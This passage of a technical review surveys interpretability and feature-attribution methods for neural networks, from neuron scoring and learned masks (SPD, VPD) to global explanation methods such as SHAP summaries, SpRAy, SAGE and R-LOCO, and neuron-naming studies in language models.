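| Activation × gradient of the top token's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
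| Activation × gradient for the token that actually came next | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Control: communities from the first rule, with members shuffled | 2.91% |

Both factors of gradient × activation contribute, but the gradient contributes more. The rules without a gradient did slightly worse than the shuffled control. That control is harder to beat than it looks, because it reuses neurons that the best rule had selected and changes only how they are grouped.

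The comparison doesn't include conductance, integrated gradients or RelP, so it doesn't show whether these repairs to the gradient would find more communities. The tests also switch neurons off by setting them to zero, the same reference the winning score uses. A neuron like h, which matters because its output is zero, would therefore score zero and also appear unnecessary when switched off. Some of the roughly 90% of prompts without a community may depend on such neurons, and others may depend on computations spread over too many neurons to form a small group.

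## 2021 onward: Masks learned over a model's internal parts

Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by their scores, then checked that keeping only those neurons preserved the prediction. Gradient descent can also search directly for a mask that preserves the prediction, as it does for pixels. Most masks over neurons, weights or connections apply to a whole task. Since 2025, researchers have also learned masks over pieces of the weights, with the mask changing for each input, which gives scores for a single prediction.

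### One mask for a whole task

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) tested how much grammar BERT had learned before training on grammatical tasks. Researchers usually train a small classifier, called a probe, on BERT's activations to test this, but a powerful probe can learn the task on its own. Cao and colleagues instead kept BERT's weights fixed and looked for a part of the network that already does the task. They gave each neuron a Hard Concrete mask value and minimised the average error on the task plus λ times the expected share of nonzero masks. At the same time, they trained a simple output layer to produce the labels.

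One task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. The masked BERT scored 86.9, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 76.7. When the researchers randomized the weights of BERT's layers, the best mask scored only 54.3. The mask had therefore mostly found an ability that BERT already had.

Such a mask is the same for every sentence, so it can't show which neurons mattered to a particular sentence. A task mask for the toy film-review model would have to keep the weights for all three words, even though many reviews contain none of them. Task masks suit questions about what a model can do. For example, *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses one to look for a subnetwork that can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

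*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) masks the connections between components and works on CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. The resulting circuits can still have hundreds of connections. The paper also warns that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), learn masks that change with every input, as DiffMask did for hidden states. They mask neither neurons nor single weights, because one computation may be spread over many of them. Instead, they write each weight matrix W as a sum of simpler matrices:

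W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

Each piece has rank one, so it computes a single number, v_c·a, from the incoming activations a and outputs that multiple of the vector u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. Training adjusts the pieces and penalises the squared difference between their sum and W.

A small network predicts each piece's causal importance g_c on the current input, as a number from 0 to 1. The piece's mask may then take any value from g_c to 1:

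m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c)·r_c, where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1.

Causal importance sets a lower limit on a piece's mask, whereas earlier methods used the learned values as the masks themselves. A piece with an importance of 0.3 can be weakened to 30% of its strength but no further. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, and one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount or removed entirely.

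A training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on an input and record its output.
2. Predict the causal importance of every piece.
3. Draw each r_c at random from 0 to 1, and replace each weight matrix with the sum of its masked pieces.
4. Run the masked model and measure how far its output diverges from the original.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance network to reduce this divergence plus a penalty, Σ|g_c|ᵖ.

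Without the penalty, the network could predict 1 for every piece and always reproduce the model's output. The penalty lowers each importance score until the masked outputs begin to change.

In the toy model, the hidden neuron computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and its two weights can form one piece that reads x₁ + x₂. With a mask of m, the full review gives h = ReLU(1 − 2m), which stays at 0 for any m of at least ½, so the piece's causal importance is ½. In a review that contains "dreadful" but not "awful", h = ReLU(1 − m), so lowering m below 1 changes the output and the importance is 1. Unlike gradient × input, causal importance gives the redundant pair a nonzero score on the full review, because training also uses masks far below 1.

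Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks with known mechanisms, which it recovered. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted it to transformers. Their importance network includes attention, so it can give the word "bank" different importances in two places in the same sentence. They decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and one that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active pieces. Removing pieces specific to one athlete's name made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sentence. With so little data, though, training can write new computations into pieces that neither sentence needs. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time.

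### Removable in any combination

SPD requires the output to stay the same under every permitted combination of masks, which is much stricter than requiring it to stay the same when all the unimportant pieces are removed together. Suppose piece A raises a logit by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tries removing them together could score both as unimportant. But removing A alone lowers the logit by 3, and removing B alone raises it by 3. If both had an importance of 0, their masks could change the logit by 3·(m_A − m_B), which ranges from −3 to 3. SPD can prevent this only by giving both an importance of 1.

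The weaker requirement would also allow a decomposition that explains nothing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes one that has a separate piece for every training input. Each piece gives the right output for its own input and has an importance of 0 on all others. Keeping only the important piece always works, but the pieces merely list the model's answers. SPD's rule excludes this decomposition because any of the other pieces may also be switched on, which would spoil the output.

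However, the rule doesn't prevent hindsight bias. If either of two pieces is enough, one can have an importance of 1 and the other 0, even if the model used both.

### Worst-case masks

Random masks rarely find the most damaging combination. Suppose 100 pieces have an importance of 0, but each changes a logit by 0.1, with half raising it and half lowering it. Turning them all off leaves the logit unchanged because their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 pieces that lower it raises it by 5.

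Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, therefore added an adversary. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), uses gradient ascent to find values of r_c that make the masked model's output as wrong as possible. Training then reduces the damage from both these masks and random ones. When they trained without the adversary, an attack could make the output worse than random guessing.

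VPD also adds a penalty on pieces that are important too often. One rank-one piece can combine two unrelated computations, and the original penalty does not favor separating them. The new penalty is larger for one piece that is important half the time than the total for two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time.

VPD split the 24 weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. On average, about 205 of these 9,972 pieces (2.1%) have nonzero importance at each token position.

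| Masks | Loss on new text | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with any importance on, all others off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Causal importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The last column shows how much of its training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss. The original model reached a loss of 2.99 after 9.4% of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 2.99 means that the 205 pieces reproduce a much weaker model. Random masks do better partly because they leave unimportant pieces at half strength on average. VPD also trains on random masks, but never directly on masks set to the importances themselves.

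Attacks do far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original output after different numbers of attack steps.

| Attack steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. By 160 steps, the attack finds pieces with low importance whose removal makes the model much worse than one that assigns equal probabilities.

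The importances are also only predictions, made by a transformer with eight layers. Its listed dimensions imply over 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it explains. Because it is an amortised explainer, it can be wrong about a particular input even if the pieces are good.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, the networks that attribution graphs use to approximate feed-forward layers. They replaced all four feed-forward layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD than with transcoders under all three ways of counting the parts.

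This comparison favoured VPD, which is trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to preserve the final output too. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations, and in another it received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders.

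With matched objectives, VPD no longer had the lowest loss. Transcoders trained and tested on the original activations raised the loss by about 0.23 with 16 active features per layer, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when the same transcoders were tested on activations that included each other's errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every version of the test.

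Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to work around a particular pattern of errors instead of imitating each layer. That seems right, but VPD's stability is less surprising because its training already replaces random selections of matrices with partly masked ones.

A different test gives better evidence that the any-combination requirement works. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the usual number of pieces, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, tend to split broad features into narrower ones when they have room for more, so the number in use grows with the number available.

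### A fresh mask for one word

For a single prompt, we can optimise the importances directly instead of relying on the network's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for "The princess lost her crown" to find which pieces the model needs to predict "her" after "lost". They froze the pieces, started from the predicted importances, and minimised the importance penalty while keeping the probability of "her" high. The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

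They ran the search twice, once using only the importances as masks and once using random and worst-case masks.

| | Search without an adversary | Search with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| With random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| With worst-case masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. The six also work for "The lady lost her crown". But on their own they give a more confident prediction than the full model does, because the search removed pieces that support other words. An attack that restores some of those pieces without the ones that normally balance them makes the prediction collapse. A search with random masks but no adversary kept 14 pieces, which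 were just as vulnerable to the attack.

A second prompt shows the same problem without an attack. In "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant output pieces of the second attention layer from the full model lowers this to 0.015, so the model needs them. But in the small network, which kept only the pieces the researchers' search had marked as important, removing the same attention pieces left the probability at about 1. Testing only the small network would therefore lead someone to conclude that this layer didn't matter.

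In the forum post that announced VPD, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team said that these results cast some doubt on subnetworks found by other methods. That includes task masks such as those of subnetwork probing, although the team did not attack those masks to check. Whether the doubt applies also depends on what a mask is meant to show. The six pieces are a valid preserving mask if everything else is switched off, but they are a poor account of everything the full model does to predict "her". Subnetwork probing needs only a valid preserving mask to show that BERT contains an ability.

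Even the 150 pieces are incomplete, since worst-case masks still lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. That attack took only four steps.

### How much robustness is enough?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to survive every adversarial choice of which parts to remove. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits it isn't using still add a little noise, as when 100 pieces each change a logit by 0.1. An unlimited adversary can keep all the noise that pushes one way and remove the rest. To survive this, a decomposition would have to label nearly every idle circuit important, which would make the explanation longer without making it much more useful. They suggest testing instead whether the output survives removals that someone might realistically make, for example to erase a model's knowledge of biology.

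This is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't explain away the results at 160 and 320 steps. The evaluation already made the adversary use the same values of r_c for 128 passages of text, to stop it from exploiting the noise on individual inputs. The masks it found therefore did great damage across many passages at once. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, and they have no threshold for how much is enough.

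It is also unclear whether the pieces are the model's real parts. Across training runs with different random seeds, the average cosine similarity between each piece and its closest counterpart was 0.52 for the reading vectors and 0.48 for the writing vectors, where 1 means identical. Per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 with their usual training, but only 0.44 when trained on the final output. A piece with high causal importance may therefore not appear in another run. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. A commenter on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that the method would struggle to separate circuits that the model uses on every token, because their importances never differ.

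### Larger models

VPD did poorly in its first outside test on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. A language model acting as judge was given four text examples on which a piece was active and one from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. The judge was right 37% of the time for VPD's pieces of GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for random guessing. Ignoring importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend, did not help on the two larger models.

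They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen learned feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature. VPD's pieces did no better than randomly chosen ones on any of the three models.

Their own method, ASPD, ties each piece to a learned feature of the activations, so the piece is active exactly when the feature is. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. On Qwen-3-8B, the odd-one-out test succeeded 57% of the time, and removing ASPD's pieces was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones.

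The comparison doesn't show which method gives more faithful scores. Cao and colleagues trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, while the original VPD run used about 13 billion, and VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. ASPD also drops the any-combination requirement, and neither of these tests uses adversarially chosen masks. Under ASPD, a piece is off when its feature is absent, but removing that piece could still change the model's output.

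## 2016 onward: From scores for single inputs to statements about the whole model

Causal importances, like all the local scores above, can change with every input. But a bank that wants to know whether its loan model relies on home ownership needs a statement about all its applicants. From 2016 onward, researchers tried to build such global explanations from local scores by picking a few representative ones, averaging them or sorting them into groups.

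### Picking, averaging and grouping

The LIME paper already included a method, submodular pick (SP-LIME), for choosing which explanations a user should read. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a search for the least redundant set of explanations, the one whose features have the greatest total importance. Suppose a user can read only two explanations, and the toy film-review model has scored two reviews that contain "dreadful" and one that contains "awful". SP-LIME picks one review with each word, so the user sees both words but doesn't learn that "dreadful" appears in twice as many reviews as "awful".

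Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, used Tree SHAP to explain every row of their datasets. The usual summary is a bar chart of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value, averaged over all the rows. For a model that predicts deaths over twenty years from 79 facts about each of 14,407 people, they also plotted one dot per person for each feature. Many medical tests had a low average but mattered a great deal for a small share of people. A bar chart hides this, because a feature that adds 0.1 to everyone's score gets the same bar as one that adds 10 to the score of one person in a hundred and nothing to the rest.

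Averages work even less well for images, because the same pixel shows something different in each picture. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of ships. Individual importance maps highlight the sails, the bow or the wheelhouse, but their average highlights the centre of the image. The method they propose, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), groups the maps instead:

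1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, such as all the pictures of horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Sort them with spectral clustering, which links each map to the ones most like it and looks for groups with few links between them.
4. Look for large gaps between successive eigenvalues of the clustering, which indicate well-separated groups, and show those groups to a person.

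They applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, and found four strategies for recognising a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two relied on a source tag, a line of text that appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Errors of this kind are named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

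SpRAy recovered the tag, which the researchers had already found by inspecting single maps by eye, and also revealed a shortcut they had missed. A neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding added to make their pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

A person still has to interpret the groups. SpRAy compares maps by position, so it split reliance on the tag into two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, although a person would call this one strategy. Later work kept the basic procedure. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended it to larger datasets, and *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to brain scans. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran it on handwritten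 digits after colouring half of the zeros red. According to that study, single maps can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Clusters can't fully show this either, because a shortcut that no image in the dataset triggers won't form a cluster.

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed global attribution mapping (GAM) for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. GAM takes the absolute scores for each input, rescales them to add up to 1, and treats them as a weighted ranking. It then sorts the rankings into K groups and represents each group by its most central member. The user sees K actual explanations and the number of inputs each one represents.

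One test of GAM used artificial data in which only feature A was informative for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half. GAM used the LIME scores of 2,000 cases to sort them into a group of 953, in which A had 93% of the importance, and a group of 1,047, in which B had 95%. Averaging the scores over all cases would have given A and B roughly equal importance, which is true of hardly any single case. When A was the informative feature in 75% of cases, its group contained 72% of all cases.

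GAM's result depends on how it measures the distance between rankings, and one of its two measures can, oddly, count a near-tie that flips as a larger difference than a complete reversal. For every pair of features that two explanations rank in opposite orders, this measure adds the product of the four weights the explanations give that pair. Two explanations that give A and B weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are therefore 0.0081 apart, while two that give them (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are 0.0576 apart, about seven times as far.

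### What an average leaves out

Signed scores can cancel when they are averaged over inputs. Let f = x₁·x₂, where each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the baseline is 0. Neither feature has any effect while the other is at 0, so each feature's Shapley value is half the output. This is ½ for two of the four possible inputs and −½ for the other two, so each feature's average is zero, although both features matter to every prediction. Averaging absolute values avoids this and gives ½ for each feature, but it no longer shows the direction of the effect.

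Absolute values don't solve every problem. One example uses the toy model, f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃, and four reviews that all contain the milder complaint, x₃.

| Review | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute score | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

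The milder complaint ranks first, but it appears in every review, so it can't explain why the model rates one review as more negative than another. For the same reason, shuffling its values among the reviews doesn't change the model's ratings.

The baseline causes this, because each local score compares a review with an empty one, and the milder complaint adds 0.5 to every such comparison. If we instead fill in absent words from the four reviews, as Kernel SHAP does, the mean absolute scores become 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Averaging scores over a dataset doesn't change what each score compares, so a user who wants to compare the reviews with each other has to build that comparison into the local scores before averaging them.

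### Importance defined over a whole dataset

Other methods start from the whole dataset. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's average error rises. If the model's outputs are correct for all four reviews, shuffling x₁ changes the output by 1 a quarter of the time, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to 0.25 on average. x₂ also scores 0.25, and x₃ scores 0.

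Shuffling can also produce inputs unlike any the model was trained on, such as reviews with only one of two words that always occur together. Retraining the model without a feature avoids this, but it has the same weakness as ROAR. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) points out that two perfectly correlated features then both look unimportant.

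Their own method, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy. Let v(S) be the amount by which the average error falls, compared with always giving the mean prediction, when the model knows only the features in S:

v(S) = E[loss(mean prediction, Y)] − E[loss(f_S(X), Y)],

where Y is the correct answer and f_S averages the model's output over the absent features. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of v, so they sum to the total reduction in error. With squared error and the four reviews, that total is the variance of the output, 0.1875. The words "dreadful" and "awful" each get half of it, and the milder complaint gets nothing.

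| Global score for the toy model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute Shapley value, empty review as baseline | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value, absent words filled in from the data | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| SAGE | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0 |

Covert and colleagues show that averaging local scores gives exactly the SAGE values if the local scores are the Shapley values of the model's loss on each input. This works because the Shapley value is linear, so the score for an average of many games is the average of their scores. The scores are averaged without taking absolute values because, if a feature reduces the error for some inputs and increases it for others, these effects should partly cancel out when we measure how much the feature helps overall. In practice, Covert and colleagues sample inputs and feature orders together,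 which is much faster than explaining every input first.

The choice of replacement values still matters. SAGE's definition uses the conditional average, but its practical algorithm uses the interventional one. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution makes the results describe the model's mechanism more and the information in the data less.

Local scores for the loss can also show when something went wrong. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deploying a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take, and deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but a plot of the room 6 feature's loss scores over time clearly showed when it happened. A similar plot for general anaesthesia had a short spike caused by a real fault in the hospital's electronic records that nobody had noticed.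 An average over the whole period could easily have hidden the spike.

### Main effects and interactions

We can also split the model itself into parts and read both local and global scores from them. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, build on a decomposition with a long history in statistics:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ is the change in the average output once we know the value of feature i. The interaction fᵢⱼ is what knowing both features adds beyond their main effects. Terms for larger groups of features are defined similarly.

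For the four reviews, f₀ is 1.25. The main effects of "dreadful" and "awful" are each 0.25 when the word is present and −0.25 when it is absent. Their interaction is −0.25 when both or neither are present and 0.25 when exactly one is. The milder complaint never varies, so its effect is part of f₀. For the review (1, 1, 1), the parts add up to the model's output, 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 1.5.

Scoring methods differ in how much of the interaction they credit to each word.

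| Share of the interaction in the score of "dreadful" | Local score for (1, 1, 1) | Global score (variance of the output) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Half, as in the Shapley value | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| All | 0 | 0.125 |

The last row is a form of occlusion, which again gives a redundant word a local score of zero. Over all four reviews, the same rule gives "dreadful" its highest global score, because the word is decisive whenever "awful" is missing. Both scores come from the same two parts of the function, so they don't conflict. The two words' global scores add up to more than the total variance of 0.1875 in the last row, which counts the interaction twice, and to less in the first row.

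Herbinger and colleagues use this decomposition to find out where methods agree. In their example, f = 3·x₁·x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄, where x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₁ averages zero. The main effect of x₁ is zero everywhere, because its effects at x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 cancel. Splitting the data by x₂ gives an effect of 3x₁ in one half and −3x₁ in the other, and every way of dividing an interaction then gives the same answer for x₁. Because x₄ is correlated with x₃, methods that fill in absent features conditionally disagree about x₄ with methods that don't. Splitting on x₃ removes this disagreement. GRANITE searches for such splits automatically, the way a decision tree is grown.

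Within each half, however, x₂ is constant, so its score is zero. It now matters only through the rule that defines the regions, and a user who reads the scores without the rule would miss its importance. Methods can also agree without being accurate, though by the theorem they agree here because the interactions they treat differently are gone.

### Scores for regions

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, turned to regions because they found fault with local scores. In their example, a model outputs x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or less, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. All features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. For an input with x₆ below zero, x₃ has no effect on the output unless x₆ changes too. Yet its Shapley value is x₃/4, because x₃ is added before x₆ in some of the feature orders that the Shapley value averages over. The Shapley value of x₁ is 3x₁/4. With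 x₃ = 0.8 and x₁ = 0.2, x₃ therefore scores 0.2, more than the 0.15 for x₁, even though the model uses only x₁ of the two.

Their theorem gives the exact Shapley values for any model made of linear pieces on box-shaped regions. It shows that a feature can have a nonzero score even if it is absent from both the formula for the input's own region and the boundaries of every region. They report that LIME also fails to identify the features that matter locally in such models.

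The paper calls these features irrelevant, which is true only near the input. The same formula gives a Shapley value of zero to a feature that no region uses, as the dummy axiom requires. The result therefore resembles Huang and Marques-Silva's objection, which also used a switch.

Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
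2. For every data point, record how much worse the prediction gets without each feature.
3. Cluster the data points by these lists of losses instead of by their original values.
4. Give every point in a cluster the cluster's average losses as its scores, and assign a new input to the nearest cluster.

They tested it on three artificial models with switches. Not counting the switches, they measured how many of the features in the active formula each method ranked at the top.

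| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Leaving out features, averaged over all data | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Local methods did about as badly as a single ranking for the whole dataset. The models suit R-LOCO, since each consists of a few regions with fixed sets of relevant features. On real diabetes data, R-LOCO also beat every other method at finding features whose removal hurt predictions, while clustering SHAP values did no better than leaving them unclustered. On California house prices, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and a rival regional method was slightly better after that.

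R-LOCO can miss regions too. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, the squared losses are the same in both regions, so clustering can't separate the two. Adding signed losses fixes this case. A deeper limitation is that R-LOCO uses only data and predictions, not the model itself. Like ROAR, it measures what a retrained model can do without a feature, so it also underrates features that have a duplicate.

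In *Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models*, Tohidian, Hill and colleagues find a neighbourhood around an input in which behaviour is stable, then measure each feature's importance across all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one in that neighbourhood. This method suits questions about the data better than questions about one particular model.

### Are global questions harder?

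In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that explaining a whole model takes more computation than explaining one prediction for some models but not for others. They consider yes-or-no classifiers and look for the smallest sufficient group of features. A local group determines the prediction for one input, whatever values the other features take, while a global group does so for every input.

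| Model | Smallest group for one input | Smallest group for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

Computer scientists believe none of the "complete" problems has a fast general algorithm, and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than the other two kinds. In a linear classifier, the weights and feature values give each feature's exact contribution to one prediction, so finding the smallest local group is easy, but finding the smallest global group requires ruling out every combination of values that could change the prediction.

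For trees and neural networks, the global problem is easier because it has only one minimal sufficient group. That group consists of exactly those features that can change the prediction by themselves for at least one input. A program can find it by starting with all the features and dropping unnecessary ones in any order. A single input, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sufficient groups. For example, "dreadful" alone and "awful" alone are both sufficient in the review that contains both words.

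The global answer is easier to find partly because it is less informative. In a large network, almost every pixel probably matters for some input, so the global group may include nearly every pixel. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) therefore relaxes the definition, requiring only that the prediction stay the same with at least a given probability, averaged over inputs.

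With this definition, keeping more features can make a local explanation worse, but Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that it still can never make a global one worse. Suppose a classifier answers "negative" if a review contains "dreadful" or "awful", and each word is present half of the time. For a review with only "dreadful", a random review gets the same answer with probability ¾. If we keep the fact that "awful" is absent, the probability falls to ½. The global problem averages this probability over all reviews, and the average rises from 0.625 to 0.75 when we keep whether each review contains "awful".

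As a result, a program can find a minimal global group in polynomial time for any model, including a neural network, if the average runs over a fixed dataset. The local problem remains NP-hard. The guarantee covers only that dataset. The theorems concern sufficient groups, so they don't establish whether averaging SHAP values is easier or more accurate than computing them for one person.

### Neurons named after a dataset

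Studies of language models often turn local scores into a global claim by naming neurons after a subject. They compute gradient × activation for each neuron on each question in a dataset, sum or average the scores, and name the highest-scoring neurons after the dataset.

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) looked for "culture-general" neurons using multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries. A neuron could get a high total score for reasons unrelated to culture, so they used two controls. They subtracted each neuron's total score on the same answer options without the questions, which removes neurons that help with the multiple-choice format. They also discarded neurons that scored high on a simple reading task whose answers were country names.

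They then set the remaining neurons to zero and asked the model questions about subjects they had not used for the search, such as education and family. In Gemma-3-12B, this lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 63.6%. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, zeroing the neurons found by the search lowered accuracy only from 75.4% to 72.8%.

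The name "culture neurons" fits some models less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing these neurons also lowered accuracy on a common-sense test from 76.7% to 52.0%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it to 72.8%. Yamamoto and colleagues note that the test contains some cultural questions, but the culture neurons clearly do more than supply knowledge about particular countries.

A neuron's total is also a poor guide to its score on any one question. For example, a neuron that scores 10 on 29 questions and −1 on another 71 has a total of 219, which ranks it above a neuron that scores 2 on all 100. Yamamoto and colleagues found that the highest-ranked culture neuron in Gemma had a positive score on only 29% of the questions they examined. They conclude that it represents various pieces of cultural knowledge rather than a general signal that a question is about culture.

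Onami and colleagues looked for neurons specific to legal reasoning. By comparing rankings across datasets, they found that a neuron can rank high for one task without being specific to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 2,055 of the top 5,570 neurons for each task were the same for all seven tasks, which included law, medicine, mathematics and translation. After the researchers removed the shared neurons from the lists, zeroing the remaining neurons for a task mostly harmed only that task. This held even in the Qwen3 models, where zeroing the full lists had damaged performance on nearly every task.

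The top neurons for Chinese, American and Swiss legal questions overlapped more than most, which Onami and colleagues take as a sign that some legal components span jurisdictions. But in four models the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medical and common-sense questions. The legal, medical and common-sense tests are all multiple-choice, unlike the mathematics and translation tests, so some of the overlap may come from the format. Yamamoto and colleagues' control without the questions could help separate the two explanations.

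Accuracy was an unreliable measure in some of these tests. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing random neurons raised accuracy on the Swiss exam from 14.2% to 43.6%. In GPT-OSS-20B, zeroing the neurons that supposedly supported common-sense reasoning raised accuracy on that test from 11.2% to 23.1%, still far below chance. The unmodified models probably failed to give answers in the expected form, so a change in accuracy could reflect a change in formatting rather than reasoning.
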